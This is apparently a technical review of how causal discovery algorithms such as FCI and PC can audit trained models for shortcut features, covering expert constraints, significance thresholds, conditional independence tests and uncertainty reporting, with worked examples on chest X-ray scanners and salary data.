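The tiers in the scanner example describe the hospital that produced the records of severity and scanner. The output comes from the network, so what an expert knows about the world may not be true of the output. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes driving models that learn to slow down near a particular building because the human drivers in the training data often did. Any driving instructor would say that the building does not affect whether one should brake. This is true of the correct action, Y, but false of the model's action, Ŷ. If the auditor uses the instructor's claim to forbid an edge from the building to Ŷ, the audit can no longer detect the reliance it was meant to find.

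A mistaken constraint can also cause errors elsewhere in the graph. Suppose the auditor of the scanner-reading network reasons that scanners don't cause disease, and so forbids the scanner from causing Ŷ. Without tiers, FCI draws scanner ↔ Ŷ. Because the scanner is not a collider, its edge with severity must then point away from it, which gives Ŷ ↔ scanner → severity. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't rely on the scanner and that the scanner affects how ill patients are. Collecting more records of the same three variables would not expose the mistake, because this graph implies the same independences as the true one. If the auditor had also imposed the tiers, the constraints would contradict the test results, and the outcome would depend on how the software resolves the conflict.

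If the auditor instead rules out any edge between the scanner and the output Ŷ, FCI still finds that severity and Ŷ are independent given the scanner, so it also removes the edge between severity and Ŷ. This leaves Ŷ with no edges. The graph then implies that the network uses none of the listed variables, even though its output matches the scanner 98% of the time.

Even a true statement about the network can lead to this kind of error if the software handles it badly. In the example, severity affects the output only through the scanner, so an auditor could correctly say that there is no edge between severity and Ŷ. Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*, found that popular implementations of PC delete such an edge without running a test. Two of them, pcalg and causal-learn, then treat the separating set as empty. Because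 the scanner is not in that set, they treat it as a collider and draw an arrowhead into it on its edge with the output. An FCI program that did the same would draw scanner ↔ Ŷ, wrongly indicating that the scanner does not affect the output. Tetrad avoids this error because it does not look for colliders when a separating set is missing, but it therefore overlooks real ones. Schubert and colleagues solve the problem by postponing the tests for these pairs instead of skipping them. Their proofs cover PC and several related algorithms, but only when there are no hidden common causes.

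Required arrows into Ŷ have the opposite effect. If a radiologist requires an arrow from fluid to the output because fluid matters for the diagnosis, the audit will report that the network uses fluid, whether or not it does. The templates in CHIME have the same problem.

An auditor can safely constrain the causal links to and from the model's output, Ŷ, only with facts about how and when the model runs. For example, Ŷ cannot have caused anything that happened before the model produced it, and a treatment that began a week later cannot have influenced Ŷ. The auditor can use knowledge about the world to constrain the links among the features. But the expert's opinion about which features *should* matter should be used only afterward, to judge whether the influences found are shortcuts. Guo and colleagues follow this order. They first measure how much each object influences the driving model,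 and then ask whether the object could physically matter.

### Comparing the model graph with the world graph

The verdict depends on comparing the model graph with the world graph, which describes the true answer Y instead of Ŷ. The world graph can come from experts, from causal discovery on records that include Y, or from both. For each feature, there are four possible results:

| Result | Example | What it suggests |
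|---|---|---|
| In both graphs | The network uses fluid in the lung to detect pneumonia | Probably legitimate |
| In neither graph | The network ignores a hospital's marker in the corner | No problem |
| Only in the model graph | The network uses the scanner | Possible shortcut |
| Only in the world graph | The network ignores a visible lesion | The network is missing something relevant |

A feature is "in the world graph" here if it has an accepted causal link, in either direction, to the true answer. Fluid in the lung, for example, is usually an effect of pneumonia, not a cause. An auditor who accepted only causes of the disease would reject most of what radiologists look for.

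A feature that appears only in the model graph is not always harmful. Cohausz and colleagues give an example in which motivation affects whether students pass each of two courses. The teacher of the first course discriminates against one gender, but the teacher of the second does not, so gender has no causal path to passing the second course. A model that predicts the second result from the first will probably still use gender, to correct for the first teacher's discrimination. The model that subtracted the effect of breakfast from a blood-sugar reading made the same kind of correction. Removing gender while keeping the first result would bias the predictions, so Cohausz and colleagues recommend removing both or neither.

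If an accurate model ignores the features that experts consider important, its accuracy must come from other features, which may include a shortcut that nobody recorded. The audit may also have missed the model's use of the experts' features, for example because the sample was too small.

A feature's presence in both graphs doesn't establish that the model should rely on it, either. A recent fall makes a hip fracture more likely, but Badgeley and colleagues objected to a model using it when the radiologist would count the same evidence again. The graphs also show only whether a feature has an influence, not its strength or direction, so a model could treat fluid as a sign of health and still pass the comparison.

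Tunyi (2026), in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, proposes a comparison of this kind for models that forecast several quantities over time, such as temperature and air pollution. The method, KARMA, builds the model graph in four steps:

1. Sort the values of each variable into two to five bins, such as low, medium and high.
2. Find the shortest recent history that the model needs. This is the shortest one for which replacing everything older with a fixed baseline changes the predictions by less than a chosen tolerance.
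3. Query the model repeatedly to estimate how likely its forecast is to fall into each bin after each such history.
4. For each variable and time lag, compare these probabilities with their average over all the bins that the variable could have been in, while the rest of the history stays fixed. Draw an arrow if the average difference exceeds a threshold.

Unlike FCI, KARMA changes the model's inputs, so its arrows come closer to showing reliance directly. It also doesn't need to infer the arrows' direction, since the forecast can't influence the past. Tunyi suggests running PCMCI, a causal discovery algorithm for time series, on the raw data to get the world graph. Agreement between the two graphs would indicate that the model has learned the right causes, and "divergence flags what the model got wrong".

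Tunyi's experiments do not include this comparison. They test whether KARMA can recover a known model graph, using five sets of artificial equations with two to eight variables. KARMA found every true arrow in four of the sets and 71% in the largest. All the arrows it drew were correct except in one medium-sized case, where 30% were false. But the "model" in each test was the set of equations that generated the data, so the model graph and the world graph were identical by design, and no model had learned anything false about the world.

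On real air-pollution data from Beijing, KARMA found that a network's temperature forecast depended strongly on dew point, a measure of humidity. An auditor would want to check an arrow like this against a world graph. Dew point might affect temperature, or both might change when a different mass of air arrives. PCMCI would not necessarily distinguish these cases, because its standard version assumes no hidden common causes. If the network's graph disagrees with the world graph, the mistake could be in the world graph.

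### When a feature is legitimate along only one path

The comparison so far gives each feature a single verdict, but a feature can influence the output in several ways. In a fracture detector, for example, older patients have thinner bones, so age is a good reason to predict a fracture. But if older patients are also more likely to be X-rayed on a portable scanner, and the model relies on which scanner was used, then age also affects the prediction through a shortcut.

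Suppose that each extra decade of age lowers bone density by 2 units and makes the portable scanner 20 percentage points more likely. The model adds 3 points to its risk score for each unit of lost density, and 10 points if the scanner is portable. In a linear model like this, the effect along a path is the product of its steps:

- Age → bone density → Ŷ: 2 × 3 = 6 points
- Age → scanner → Ŷ: 0.2 × 10 = 2 points

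A decade of age therefore adds 8 points in total, of which 6 are legitimate and 2 come from the shortcut. Age is only partly a shortcut, so an auditor who removed its whole effect would also remove the useful information about bones.

Research on fairness has developed this idea furthest. Under counterfactual fairness, a prediction must be the same as it would have been if the person's protected attribute, such as sex or race, had been different. Path-specific fairness blocks the attribute's influence along only some causal paths. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) explains that this lets institutions decide which paths are admissible. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) gives business necessity as an example of an allowed path. In that case, a fair prediction keeps only the influence that passes through a genuine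 requirement of the job.

The same approach can cover both unfairness and shortcuts. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) sorts the paths in one small example into legitimate, unfair and spurious. A protected attribute has a legitimate effect on the outcome through one feature and an unfair direct effect. The environment, here the hospital, has a legitimate effect on the outcome but also produces an artefact in the data that has no effect on the outcome. A model can therefore legitimately use the hospital as an input, but not the artefact.

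Most of this work concerns paths to a real outcome, but the paths can also end at a model's output. *PopResume* (2026) measures path-specific effects in language models that screen job applications. It sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the outcome, background variables that the attribute does not affect, and intermediate variables that it may affect. Experts therefore don't have to draw every causal arrow, which makes the approach more practical when there are many features.

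A shortcut audit with FCI gives only part of the information needed for a path-specific verdict. If any edge on a path has a circle, the path is only possible. FCI also doesn't estimate effect sizes, so an auditor would have to calculate the 6 points and the 2 points separately.

### When the evidence does not settle the verdict

Different algorithms can also produce different graphs from the same data, and so support different verdicts. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, showed this with the UCI Adult dataset, which researchers often use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They ran PC, FCI and GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) on the same features, then looked for directed paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary. GES looks for the graph with the best score and, like PC, assumes no hidden common causes.

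| Algorithm | Result | Claim it seems to support |
|---|---|---|
| PC | A direct arrow from sex to salary, and paths through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours | Sex affects salary in several ways |
| GES | A direct path from sex, but no directed path from race | Sex affects salary, but race does not |
| FCI | A fully directed path from marital status only | The effects of race, sex and age are unresolved |

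An organisation that ran only GES could report that race has no effect on salary. One that ran only PC could start a debate about whether working hours are a legitimate reason for a pay gap. One that ran only FCI would have no grounds for a firm conclusion about race or sex. The three results don't deserve equal weight. PC and GES can draw more definite arrows partly because they assume there are no hidden common causes, and the dataset doesn't directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or access to education.

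Zanna and colleagues list no expert constraints for these graphs, although some would be uncontroversial. For example, a person's salary does not change their age or race. Tiers would put an arrowhead at salary on any edge between salary and age or race, but FCI might still leave a circle at the other end.

The outcome in this comparison is the salary people actually earned, so these are world graphs, not model graphs. An auditor who compares a model graph with one of them would inherit its uncertainty. If the model uses race, that would look like a departure from the world under the GES graph, while the FCI graph would leave open whether it is one. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison with heart failure data and calculates which paths and variables carry the bias under each algorithm's graph.

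Zanna and colleagues propose wording that keeps this uncertainty visible. If an algorithm finds no path from race to salary, they recommend writing that "no race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification", not that race has no causal influence. If the evidence points in no clear direction, they recommend reporting "unresolved under the available causal evidence" as a legitimate finding and explaining what is unresolved, why it matters and what further evidence could help.

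They also suggest a Causal Card, a form that records a claim, the graphs behind it, the main assumptions and omissions, and how well the claim holds under plausible alternatives. It labels each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and states what the organisation will do about it. The label applies to one claim, not the whole graph, because the same graph can give strong evidence about one feature and none about another.

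In a shortcut audit, an entry might read: "The scanner is a possible cause of the output. We could not rule out a hidden common cause, because nobody recorded how ill the patients were." The hospital can see from this what to record next. The entry also separates whether the network uses the scanner, which more data could show, from whether it should, which people have to decide. Zanna and colleagues note that decisions like this may need input from lawyers and the people affected as well as technical experts. Education, for instance, can be seen as a fair qualification or as a sign of past disadvantage. Zanna and colleagues have not yet tested whether auditors and managers who use the cards draw more careful conclusions.

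## How much does the verdict depend on the significance threshold?

The auditor's choice of significance threshold, called alpha, can change the verdict even when the data, the algorithm and the expert's constraints stay the same. Suppose an audit covers 239 chest X-rays, 12 of which have a hospital's marker in the corner. The network labels 9 of these 12 as pneumonia (75%), and 110 of the other 227 (48%). A chi-square test, which compares these counts with those expected under independence, gives a p-value of 0.073. With an alpha of 0.05, FCI treats the marker and the output as independent and deletes the edge between them. With an alpha of 0.1, it keeps the edge at this step, and the auditor may report a shortcut.

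Researchers use both values, and stricter ones. Sani and colleagues ran their bird and X-ray audits at 0.05. *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) ran FCI at 0.1 to decide which features a medical prediction model should rely on. *Shaky Structures* (Hulse, Eisty and Menzies, 2025) used 0.01 for causal graphs of software bugs.

### A strict threshold favours the model

In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does not work, so a strict alpha guards against approving a useless drug. In a shortcut audit, the null hypothesis is that the model does not use the feature. A strict alpha therefore guards against reporting a shortcut that isn't there, but makes a real one easier to miss, because FCI deletes the edge between the feature and the model's output whenever it fails to find an association.

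A small sample has the same effect as a strict alpha. The table shows how strongly two yes-or-no variables must correlate in the sample for FCI to keep the edge between them when it holds no other variables fixed.

| Cases | Alpha 0.01 | Alpha 0.05 | Alpha 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.023 |

With 239 cases, correlations below about 0.13 count as independence at an alpha of 0.05, and correlations below about 0.17 do at 0.01. If half the images come from a portable scanner and half get a positive result, a correlation of 0.13 means that the rate of positive results differs by 13 percentage points between portable and other scanners. For a rarer feature, such as a marker on 5% of the images, the rates must differ by about 29 points to reach the same correlation.

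A loose alpha has the opposite problem, because chance associations can make the model appear to rely on features it doesn't use. If the tests work as intended, such a feature keeps its edge to the output at most about 5% of the time at an alpha of 0.05. There is no such limit on how often a real shortcut loses its edge, which depends on the strength of the association and the size of the sample. For a weak association in a small sample, it can happen most of the time.

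Statisticians who study these algorithms treat alpha as a setting to tune. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that alpha balances false edges against missing ones and should shrink as the sample grows. With a fixed alpha of 0.05, the test would wrongly reject 5% of true independences even with a million cases. With a large sample, a test can use a stricter alpha and still detect most real associations. Sani and colleagues used 0.05 for both 239 X-rays and 3,538 bird photographs, so the X-ray audit was far more likely to miss a weak influence.

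A single test can delete an edge, so the number of tests matters too. The X-ray audit had seven findings and did not limit how many of them FCI could hold fixed. FCI could therefore test the edge between one finding and the output up to 64 times, once for each combination of the other six.

The tests that hold the most features fixed are usually the weakest. A chi-square test divides the images into groups that agree on the fixed features and looks for an association within each group. Six yes-or-no findings make 64 groups. The 119 control images have no findings, so they all fall into one group, which leaves at most 120 images for the other 63. Holding four features fixed makes only 16 groups but still greatly weakens the test. With 239 images spread well across the groups and an alpha of 0.05, a correlation within the groups would have to be about 0.22 to have an even chance of detection,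 compared with 0.13 when nothing is fixed. This is why Sani and colleagues allowed at most four fixed features in the bird audit.

Alpha has the opposite effect in the world graph, which shows how features relate to the true outcome. The method of Bhasker and colleagues penalises a model for relying on features that FCI has not linked to the true outcome. With a looser alpha, FCI links more features to the outcome, so the model can use more of them without a penalty. To miss as few shortcuts as possible, an auditor comparing the two graphs should therefore use a loose alpha for the model graph and a strict one for the world graph, and accept more false alarms.

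### One wrong deletion can clear another feature

When a test misses an association, the verdict can also change for a feature that the test did not involve. The previous section described a network that recognises the scanner, in a hospital where severely ill patients usually get the portable one. Suppose the links are weaker, with a correlation of 0.3 between severity and scanner and 0.4 between scanner and output. Severity is related to the output only through the scanner, so their correlation is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

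With 239 images, FCI will almost always detect the first two correlations. It will miss the third in about 54% of samples at an alpha of 0.05, and in about 76% at 0.01. When it does, the error spreads:

1. FCI deletes the edge between severity and output, and stores an empty separating set, because it was holding nothing fixed.
2. It never tests this pair with the scanner held fixed, which would have given the correct separating set.
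3. Because the scanner is not in the separating set, FCI treats it as a collider and draws arrowheads at the scanner on both of its edges.
4. The edge between scanner and output becomes scanner ↔ Ŷ, which means that the scanner is not a cause of the output.

In the correct graph, the scanner is a cause of the output, or at least a possible one. The auditor would still see the association between scanner and output, but would attribute it to a hidden common cause and wrongly conclude that the scanner is not a cause. Telling FCI that severity comes before the choice of scanner would not help, because that constraint also puts an arrowhead at the scanner, which is consistent with the wrong graph.

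Averin and colleagues describe an asymmetry between the two kinds of error. Wrongly rejecting independence adds a false edge, while wrongly accepting it removes a true edge and can also make the separating sets that the algorithm needs to orient other edges incorrect.

*Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four variables: education, race, occupation and income. A version of PC ran 14 tests on data generated from a known graph. All eight associations it reported were real, but five of the six independences were false. Some results also contradicted each other. Education and occupation were associated, and became independent once income was held fixed, which is possible only if income is related to both. However, another test found occupation and income to be independent. The algorithm gave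 no warning of the conflict and returned a graph with a single edge, between occupation and race.

### The missing circle in numbers

In the shapes example from Sani and colleagues, the auditor leaves the circle off the feature list, and the only sign of the omission is the edge R ↔ Ŷ between the rectangle and the output. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on one test. The following figures are not in their paper but follow from its equations, assuming as before that the network learned the best rule and predicts a response whenever the image contains a vertical bar or a circle.

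Rectangles are then only slightly more common in images with a predicted response, and their correlation with the output is 0.030. In a sample with this correlation, the p-value would be about 0.03 with 5,000 images and 0.17 with 2,000. An auditor using an alpha of 0.05 would keep the edge in the larger sample and delete it in the smaller one.

Real samples vary around the true correlation. The table shows how often the edge would survive this one test over many repeated samples.

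| Images | Alpha 0.01 | Alpha 0.05 | Alpha 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11% | 28% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 34% | 58% | 70% |
| 20,000 | 96% | 99% | Over 99% |

With 5,000 images and the usual alpha of 0.05, the audit is only slightly more likely than not to keep the edge. An auditor who used only the 2,000 test images, to avoid images the network might have memorised, would lose the edge about 72% of the time. Keeping the edge 90% of the time would require about 11,300 images at an alpha of 0.05 and about 16,000 at 0.01.

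If the edge disappears, the ring of four variables becomes a chain, R – H – V – Ŷ. The two colliders are also lost, and the constraint on the output leaves R o–o H o–o V o→ Ŷ. The verdict on the vertical bar is still "possible cause", but the graph no longer indicates that the network relies on something the auditor has not recorded.

FCI fails here because it starts with the weakest test. Among images without a vertical bar, the correlation between the rectangle and the output is 0.11, and 2,500 images are more than enough to detect it. But FCI never tests for this correlation if it has already deleted the edge between the two.

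### The choice of test

Alpha is useful only if the test can detect the kind of influence the model has learned. Fisher's z-test, which Averin and colleagues describe as the default for continuous data in most software, detects linear relationships. If a network labels both very dark and very bright images as diseased, its output may have no correlation with brightness. The test would then usually miss the network's reliance on brightness at any common alpha. An auditor could detect this reliance by sorting the images into dark, medium and bright groups and running a chi-square test.

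Sorting values into bins causes a different problem when the binned variable is the one that FCI holds fixed. Suppose severity follows a bell curve, and two continuous variables each have a correlation of 0.5 with it but are independent of each other once it is fixed. If the auditor has recorded severity only as "mild" or "severe", split at the midpoint, the two variables still have a correlation of about 0.11 within each group, because patients with the same label differ in how ill they are. At an alpha of 0.05, a test that assumes straight-line relationships would wrongly keep the edge between the two variables about 39% of the time with 239 cases and about 93% with 1,000. A larger sample therefore makes the false accusation more likely, and a stricter alpha only raises the sample size at which it becomes likely.

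Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can avoid such problems in general. A test is valid at an alpha of 0.05 if it wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. If the variable held fixed is continuous, a valid test also rejects independence at most 5% of the time when the other two variables are dependent, for every continuous distribution and every sample size. It is therefore no better at finding dependence than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

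Suppose an auditor records the brightness of each image to many decimal places and holds it fixed. The last few decimals could encode which scanner took the image. Brightness would then determine the scanner, so the scanner and the output would be independent given brightness. An auditor who did not know the code could not distinguish these data from data in which the network relies on the scanner.

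Such codes are not a realistic worry in a hospital, and practical tests rule them out by assuming the relationships are smooth or simple. The theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, so the audit also needs a subject expert to judge whether it is reasonable.

The theorem does not apply when the variable held fixed has only a few possible values, because the auditor can then test each group separately and combine the results. The findings held fixed in the X-ray audit are yes-or-no, so the theorem does not apply there. The number of images in each group is what limits that audit.

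For continuous variables, Shah and Peters propose a test in which the auditor predicts both the feature and the output from the variables held fixed, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The false rejection rate stays close to alpha if both predictions are accurate enough. However, the test can miss influences that cancel out. If the portable scanner raises the network's score for older patients and lowers it equally for younger ones, the average correlation between the errors can be zero.

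An alpha of 0.05 does not guarantee a 5% rate of false rejections, because the real rate is unknown in practice (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*). They measured the rate for three common tests on simulated data, holding different numbers of variables fixed, and warn that it can be higher when more variables are held fixed. Averin and colleagues recommend reporting the test, the alpha, the largest number of variables held fixed and the most important separating sets. They note that few of the biomedical studies they reviewed even report which test was used.

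### Repeating the audit with other thresholds and samples

The simplest check is to run the audit at several values of alpha and see whether the verdict changes. If the audit finds that the scanner is a cause of the output at every alpha from 0.001 to 0.1, the threshold matters little. If it finds this only at 0.1, the auditor should report that.

No published audit of a trained model seems to report results across a range of significance thresholds, and results from other uses of causal discovery are mixed. *Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data* (2026) compares methods for finding the source of a fault, and their ranking was much the same at thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. But any one method could still have produced different edges at different thresholds.

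In *Separation-based causal discovery for extremes* (2025), changing alpha made little difference to accuracy on simulated data, but the graphs for real data from the Danube lost edges as alpha fell from 0.05 to 0.001. The paper favours the graph at 0.005, partly because it is easy to interpret. An auditor should be wary of choosing alpha this way, because a graph with fewer edges at the output is easier to interpret but also shows fewer potential shortcuts.

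Hulse and colleagues found much more instability. They ran PC, FCI and two other algorithms on 23 datasets about software projects, and varied the project, the software release, the sample and the algorithms' settings. By their measure, over half the edges changed. For example, PC's graph for one release of a program showed longer code causing bugs, while its graph for an earlier release showed bugs affecting code length.

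Their measure, the Jaccard index, makes the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. It divides the number of edges two graphs share by the number that appear in either, and counts a reversed edge as a different one. When they ran two randomly chosen algorithms on the same data, the median index was 0.25. They conclude that one algorithm usually misses three-quarters of another's edges, but two graphs with ten edges each and an index of 0.25 would share four edges, so each would miss six of the other's ten. The index was much higher for consecutive releases of the same software.

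The bootstrap samples that Sani and colleagues used also help check stability by showing how chance errors in one test affect the rest of the graph. But how often an edge appears in them still depends on alpha, and for a single test, that frequency is little more than a rescaled p-value. If the marker's edge depended only on the test in the opening example, it would appear in about 22% of bootstrap samples at an alpha of 0.01, 43% at 0.05 and 56% at 0.1.

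The frequency is also not the probability that the edge is real. Even if a feature and the output are independent, they will have a small correlation in the original sample by chance, and each bootstrap sample adds more chance variation. At an alpha of 0.05, a single test therefore rejects independence in about 17% of bootstrap samples on average, instead of 5%. A real but weak influence can have a frequency just as low.

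The verdict also depends on the number of bootstrap samples. *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (Li and Ortiz, 2026) used only 20 to check a causal graph of traffic data, which gives a frequency of 50% a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. The margin falls to about 10 points with the 100 samples that Sani and colleagues used for X-rays. Drawing more bootstrap samples reduces this error, but it cannot make up for having too few original images.

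The traffic study also shows why a missing edge doesn't imply a missing effect. Li and Ortiz used PC with constraints, such as forbidding traffic density from causing the weather. The resulting graph had no direct edge from weather to traffic density. But when they used a regression to compare about 1,800 rainy periods with 7,700 clear ones at city intersections, they found lower density in the rain, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Weather could affect density indirectly, or PC could have deleted a real edge.

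### Controlling false discoveries

An audit can involve hundreds of tests, so some features will be flagged by chance even though the model does not rely on them. Most software does not correct for this. *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the PC Algorithm* (Strobl and Spirtes, 2016) presents a version of PC that does. This version combines the p-values from the individual tests into an upper bound on the p-value for each edge, and uses these bounds to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported edges that are false. In the paper's experiments, it estimated and controlled this rate more accurately than the alternatives. It assumes there are no hidden common causes, so it cannot simply replace FCI in an audit.

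The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction guards against falsely reporting a shortcut, which is less worrying than missing one. It remains valid when the tests depend on each other, as they do here, but it is strict. The X-ray audit has eight variables and therefore 28 possible edges. If only one edge stood out, its p-value would have to be below about 0.00045 to keep the false discovery rate under 5%. With 239 images, that requires a correlation of about 0.23, compared with 0.13 without the correction. The correction therefore makes a reported shortcut more credible, but it also makes the audit miss more shortcuts.

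Daniel Malinsky, who worked on the original audit, has since proposed a method that limits wrong deletions and prefers graphs with more edges. Zhao (2026) describes it in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* as a way to choose a graph for estimating an effect. The method is closer to what a shortcut audit needs, because auditors investigate an extra edge further but may stop investigating if an edge is missing.

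### Checking the finished graph

Some wrong deletions leave contradictions that the auditor can find afterwards. In the shapes example, the chain R – H – V – Ŷ implies that the rectangle is independent of the output once the vertical bar is fixed. With 5,000 images, the test that FCI skipped would clearly show this is false.

*Choosing DAG Models Using Markov and Minimal Edge Count* (2024) describes the Markov Checker, which automates this kind of check. It tests the independences that a graph implies and checks whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1, as they should be if the graph is right. An auditor could use it to compare the graphs from different alphas. However, the paper pairs this check with a preference for graphs with fewer edges, which in an audit favours clearing the model when the evidence is weak. The paper also deals with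 graphs without hidden common causes, so an auditor would have to adapt the check to the output of FCI.

Eulig and colleagues add a baseline for judging how many contradictions are too many. They shuffle the names of the variables in a graph and count how many of the independences implied by the shuffled graph are contradicted by the data. The shuffled graphs imply the same number of independences, with the same numbers of variables held fixed, so a faulty test should affect them about as much as the original. Unless the original has significantly fewer contradictions than the shuffled graphs, the data give no reason to trust it. Graphs from both experts and algorithms often failed this check.

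Russo and colleagues also resolve the contradictions. Their method discards as few test results as possible, counting stronger results more heavily, so that the rest can all be true of one graph. The auditor can see which results it discarded and why, and can require it to keep one of them. But a graph without contradictions can still be wrong. In the example with four variables, an earlier version of the method kept nine test results, two of them false, and produced a graph with one correct edge and two wrong ones.

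### Intervals that allow for a wrong graph

An auditor may also want to know how strongly a feature influences the output. The usual approach is to learn a graph, use it to decide which variables to adjust for, and calculate a confidence interval for the effect. This approach treats the learned graph as certain. If the learning step could easily have produced a different graph, a nominal 95% interval will contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. Zhao analyses the trade-offs of making the interval *honest*, meaning that it contains the true effect at least 95% of the time whichever candidate graph is true.

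The consequences depend on which edge is weak. For example, suppose the scanner directly adds 2 points to a network's risk score, and its association with whether the patient was lying down accounts for another 3. The scanner's total effect is 5 points if the scanner determines the patient's position, but only 2 if the position determines the choice of scanner.

Severity can distinguish the two cases if it affects the choice of scanner but not the position directly. Patients with severe disease will then be lying down more often if the scanner determines the position, while severity and position will be unrelated if the position determines the scanner. But if severity hardly affects the choice of scanner, it will be almost unrelated to position either way, and the auditor cannot tell from the data whether the effect is 2 or 5. Zhao calls such a weak edge *malignant*. A valid interval has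 to cover both values, so it stays at least 3 points wide however many images the auditor collects.

A weak edge between scanner and position is *benign* because the part of the effect that depends on the edge's direction shrinks as the edge weakens, which brings the two possible answers closer together. The honest interval then needs to be at most a bounded factor longer than the usual one, and often doesn't need to be longer at all. Even so, Zhao shows in a four-variable model that choosing a graph and then reporting its interval can give less than 95% coverage when the edge is benign, whatever alpha the auditor uses to choose the graph.

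Zhao's results require linear relationships, normally distributed noise and no hidden common causes, so they do not directly cover an audit with FCI. They do share the audit's one constraint, that the outcome affects nothing else. Zhao also reviews a 2026 method that corrects intervals when FCI has chosen the graph from the same data. Its exact guarantee holds only if the analysis adjusts for every variable directly informative about the outcome, a condition that usually fails.

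The interval in the malignant case is long partly because the auditor reports only one. Zhao shows that an auditor can instead calculate a separate interval for each candidate graph and report all of them, and that their combined length still shrinks as the sample grows. In the scanner example, the auditor would report that the effect is close to 2 points or close to 5, depending on whether the scanner determines the patient's position. The hospital's radiographers could probably say whether it does without any statistics.

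## What happens when the expert is wrong?

An expert's false claim can hide an influence, make one appear where none exists, or reverse one, depending on the claim's form. Auditors can avoid some of these errors if they don't let opinions about which features matter determine the edges into Ŷ. But mistakes about the features themselves, or about when they were recorded, can also change the audit's conclusion.

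| False claim | Example | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden edge | The expert rules out any link between age and scanner, although older patients get the portable scanner more often | Hides the influence that age has on the output through the scanner |
| Required edge | The expert insists that severity affects the choice of scanner, although the hospital assigns scanners at random | Invents an effect of severity on the scanner |
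| Ordering | The expert places the radiologist's report before the model's output, although the radiologist saw the output first | Makes the output's influence on the report look like a possible influence of the report on the output |

The ordering example violates the original audit's only constraint, that Ŷ causes none of the features. Sani and colleagues could assume this because radiologists had written the reports before the network existed. In a hospital that already uses the model, a radiologist who sees a positive result may look harder for fluid in the lung and mention it more often. Ŷ then influences the recorded finding, but the constraint forbids that arrow, so FCI draws fluid o→ Ŷ instead, and the auditor mistakes an effect of the model for a sensible basis for its decisions.

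The required edge in the table can hide a shortcut as well as add a false arrow. Suppose the network recognises the scanner and bases its output on it. Because the hospital assigns scanners at random, severity is unrelated to both the scanner and the output. Without the expert, FCI would draw scanner o→ Ŷ and leave severity unconnected. If the software keeps the required arrow from severity to scanner whatever the tests show, the graph contains the chain severity – scanner – Ŷ. FCI then treats the scanner as a collider, because severity and Ŷ were independent with nothing held fixed, and draws scanner ↔ Ŷ. That edge means the scanner does not cause the output, so the expert's false claim about the hospital leads FCI to rule out a shortcut the network does use.

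### A false claim that nothing is hidden

An auditor can also make a false claim by choosing an algorithm. Choosing PC or GES, for instance, means assuming there are no hidden common causes. That assumption is false in the shapes example from Sani and colleagues, where the unrecorded circle links the rectangle to the output and FCI draws R ↔ Ŷ.

Suppose the auditor runs PC on the same four variables and gets the same test results:

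1. PC finds the same ring of edges as FCI: H – V – Ŷ – R – H.
2. The tests imply that R and Ŷ are both colliders, which would put arrowheads at both ends of the edge between them.
3. PC has no way to represent a hidden common cause, so it can keep only one of these arrowheads.
4. The constraint that Ŷ causes nothing rules out an arrow from Ŷ to R, which leaves R → Ŷ.

The audit now reports that the network uses rectangles, although adding or erasing a rectangle would not change its prediction. Rectangles don't affect the subject's response either, so the auditor would probably call them a shortcut. The graph also no longer shows that a feature is missing. If the auditor retrained the network on images where rectangles were equally common with and without a response, the network could keep using circles.

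More data could reveal the mistake, but the sample would have to be very large. The wrong graph implies that the horizontal bar is independent of the output once the vertical bar and the rectangle are fixed, but a slight dependence remains. Among images with a rectangle and no vertical bar, a network that has learned the best rule predicts a response for 53% of those with a horizontal bar and 55% of those without one. At an alpha of 0.05, a test on 5,000 images would detect this difference in only about one sample in six. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 42,000 images.

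### What correct knowledge adds

Most experiments on expert error generate data from a known world graph, give an algorithm some true and false statements about the graph, and count how many edges the algorithm gets right. Most also assume that there are no hidden common causes. These experiments show how false statements affect the algorithm's search, but they don't audit a trained model, so they don't measure how often an auditor would reach the wrong verdict about one.

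Many of these experiments use NOTEARS, a 2018 algorithm that searches for a graph without independence tests. It gives every possible arrow a weight and gradually adjusts the weights to predict each variable from the others as accurately as possible. To rule out cycles, it requires tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0, where W is the table of weights and d is the number of variables. Squaring each weight (W∘W) makes them all nonnegative, and the rest of the formula adds up the strength of every closed loop, so the total is zero only if there are no loops.

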